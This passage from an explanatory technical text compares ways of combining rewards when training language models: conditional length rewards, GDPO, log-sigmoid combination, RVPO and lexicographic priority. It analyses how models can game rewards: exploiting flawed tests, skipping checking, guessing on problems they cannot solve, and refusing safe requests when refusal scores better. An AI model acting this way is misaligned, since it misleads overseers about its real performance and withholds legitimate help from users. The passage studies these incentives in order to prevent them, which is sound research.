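| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward let the model write longer solutions to hard problems, and with GDPO it became more accurate than the original. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. The weight also became a more useful control, because lowering it now steadily increased the number of long responses.

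Choosing the threshold is harder when T varies by degree. In a coding experiment by Liu and colleagues, T was the share of tests that a program passed, and a program received the length reward only if it passed all of them. This protects T well, but programs that pass most tests get no reward for being short. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule adds the two rewards for any program that passes at least 80% of the tests, so a short program that passes 80% gets 1.8, while a long one that passes them all gets 1.

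Li and colleagues' formula needs no threshold, but it has a similar problem when T varies by degree. At λ = 1, a response with T = 0.6 and E = 1 scores 0.6, while one with T = 1 and E = 0 scores 0.5.

### The log-sigmoid "and"

Reward model scores have no natural threshold for what counts as good enough. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) creates one by choosing a reference response for each prompt. A response counts as good on some property if people would prefer it to the reference. As in PAR, the gap between the two scores gives P, the predicted probability that they would.

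The combined reward is ln P_T + ln P_E, the logarithm of P_T × P_E. If judgments of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is good on both. In the table, a satisfied property has P = 0.9 and an unsatisfied one has P = 0.1.

| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid sum | −4.61 | −2.41 | −2.41 | −0.21 |

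Once E is satisfied, even an infinitely high score adds only 0.11, so an extreme exploit gains very little. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the first response is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both.

The researchers trained a small version of PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. A response counted as a success if a separate evaluator scored it above the original model's median on both properties. At the same KL divergence, the transformed rewards produced more successes than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The transformed rewards also did better when the researchers sampled many responses and kept the best, a setting with little reward hacking. This suggests that favoring balanced responses helped for reasons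 beyond reducing reward hacking.

The rule still treats T and E alike, so if P_T falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while P_E rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the total stays the same. When each reward is 0 or 1, the rule is a rescaled plain sum, and Li and colleagues found that it collapsed as the plain sum did.

The choice of reference also matters. If the reference is too weak, a reward stops having much effect while responses are still poor, and if it is too strong, the transformation barely changes the raw scores. Using a fixed reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than leaving the rewards untransformed.

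### Penalizing uneven scores

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, soften the minimum rule. They first standardize each reward within the group, as GDPO does. If a response has standardized scores Z₁ to Z_M on M rewards, its advantage is

−(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))/M].

This is close to the average score when k is near zero, and it approaches the lowest score as k grows. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the scores, so a response with uneven scores loses advantage. The table counts a satisfied reward as +1 and an unsatisfied one as −1.

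| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RVPO, k = 2 | −1 | −0.66 | −0.66 | 1 |

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions, with 5 to 17 criteria for each prompt. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the 14B model's best checkpoints averaged 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with GDPO over five runs. By the end of training, RVPO averaged 0.217 and GDPO 0.042. A strict minimum, which uses only the lowest score, gave 0.243 at best and 0.157 at the end, so it did not collapse as it had in Li and colleagues' tests. RVPO's advantage was less clear at 7B, where GRPO with a single overall score from the judge finished slightly ahead of it.

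RVPO gives the most weight to whichever score is lowest, regardless of which reward the developer trusts. If eight answers are all wrong and one is short, the trusted reward T is the same for all of them and standardizes to 0. At k = 2, the short answer still gets an advantage of 0.34, while the others get −0.22. RVPO can also amplify noise. When the researchers replaced one criterion's labels with coin flips, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and the strict minimum gave it 2.10 times.

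### Strict priority

Lexicographic reinforcement learning maximizes T first and uses E only to choose among policies that tie on T, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only when their first letters match. This method ranks policies without assigning each one a single payoff.

| Rule | Neither | E only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Worst | Third | Second | Best |

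For these four outcomes, any weighted sum with w above 0.5 gives the same order as strict priority. This doesn't always hold for averages over many responses, where strict priority prefers a policy with T = 0.50 and E = 0 to one with T = 0.49 and E = 1.

A large enough weight w on T can still select the same policy as strict priority. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. If the highest T among these policies is Δ above the next-highest and E has a range of R, any w above R/(R + Δ) is enough, as in the earlier case of a trusted reward with a gap.

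If T can fall by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no such weight. Suppose x, between 0 and 1, is the amount of checking that a model skips, with T = 1 − x² and E = x. Strict priority chooses x = 0. The weighted sum is highest at

x = (1 − w)/(2w)

when w is at least 1/3, and this is above zero for every w below 1. At w = 0.99, the model skips about 0.5% of the checking and loses only 0.000026 of T. Raising w further shrinks the loss but never removes it.

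In practice, strict priority needs a tolerance because estimated values rarely tie exactly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep every action whose estimated future T is within τ of the best, then choose the one with the most E. In the first question-answering example, raising the tolerance from zero to just above 0.05 changes the selected answer from the long worked one to the concise one.

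They prove that the method learns a strict-priority policy in finite tasks if τ is smaller than the gap between any two different action values and standard learning conditions hold. Developers rarely know this gap. With a larger τ, the agent can lose a little T at every step, and the total loss can reach τ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of τ = 0.01 allows a total loss of one point.

For neural networks, Skalse and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to keep T within a shrinking tolerance of the best level reached so far in training. Unlike the constraints discussed earlier, this method doesn't require the developer to know in advance what floor is achievable.

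Strict priority still rewards E when a model can't earn T. In one experiment, an agent driving through a busy intersection had to avoid collisions first and reach its destination second. Agents trained with each of the methods tested collided about as often as a random agent, but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which is reasonable if the second reward is useful, but if it is exploitable, the same rule trains a model to guess on every problem it can't solve. The gate avoids this by giving no reward for E alone.

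### Flawed, rare and competing priorities

A gate has every flaw of the trusted reward it depends on, and it can strengthen the incentive to exploit those flaws. Suppose a short program passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them. At λ = 1, it gets a reward of 1, while a long program that passes honestly gets 0.5. With correctness alone, both would have received the same reward. In the PURE experiment described earlier, repetitive responses passed the answer check, so a gate on that check would have rewarded them too.

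A gate also doesn't help when successes are rare, because most groups then contain no correct answer to reinforce. Developers sometimes add a second reward to guide a model through this stage, but the gate withholds it until T is satisfied. Hints or easier problems can raise the success rate without rewarding failed answers.

The hardest case is two rewards that both deserve priority. Suppose a chatbot should be both safe and correct. If correctness opens the gate, a correct but dangerous answer earns 0.5 at λ = 1, while a safe refusal earns 0. If safety opens it, the refusal earns 0.5. When an attempt would be either safe and correct or unsafe, the model then earns more on average by refusing if the chance of a safe and correct answer is below 50%. Requiring both can make success too rare to learn from. Li and colleagues list several primary rewards as a problem for future work.

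In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert prefer a gradual trade-off that penalizes losses much more heavily than it rewards gains. On a simple task with breakable bottles, their agent learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before pursuing performance. Their approach still requires someone to put the objectives on comparable scales. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act, and suggest that this could be a good time for it to ask a person.
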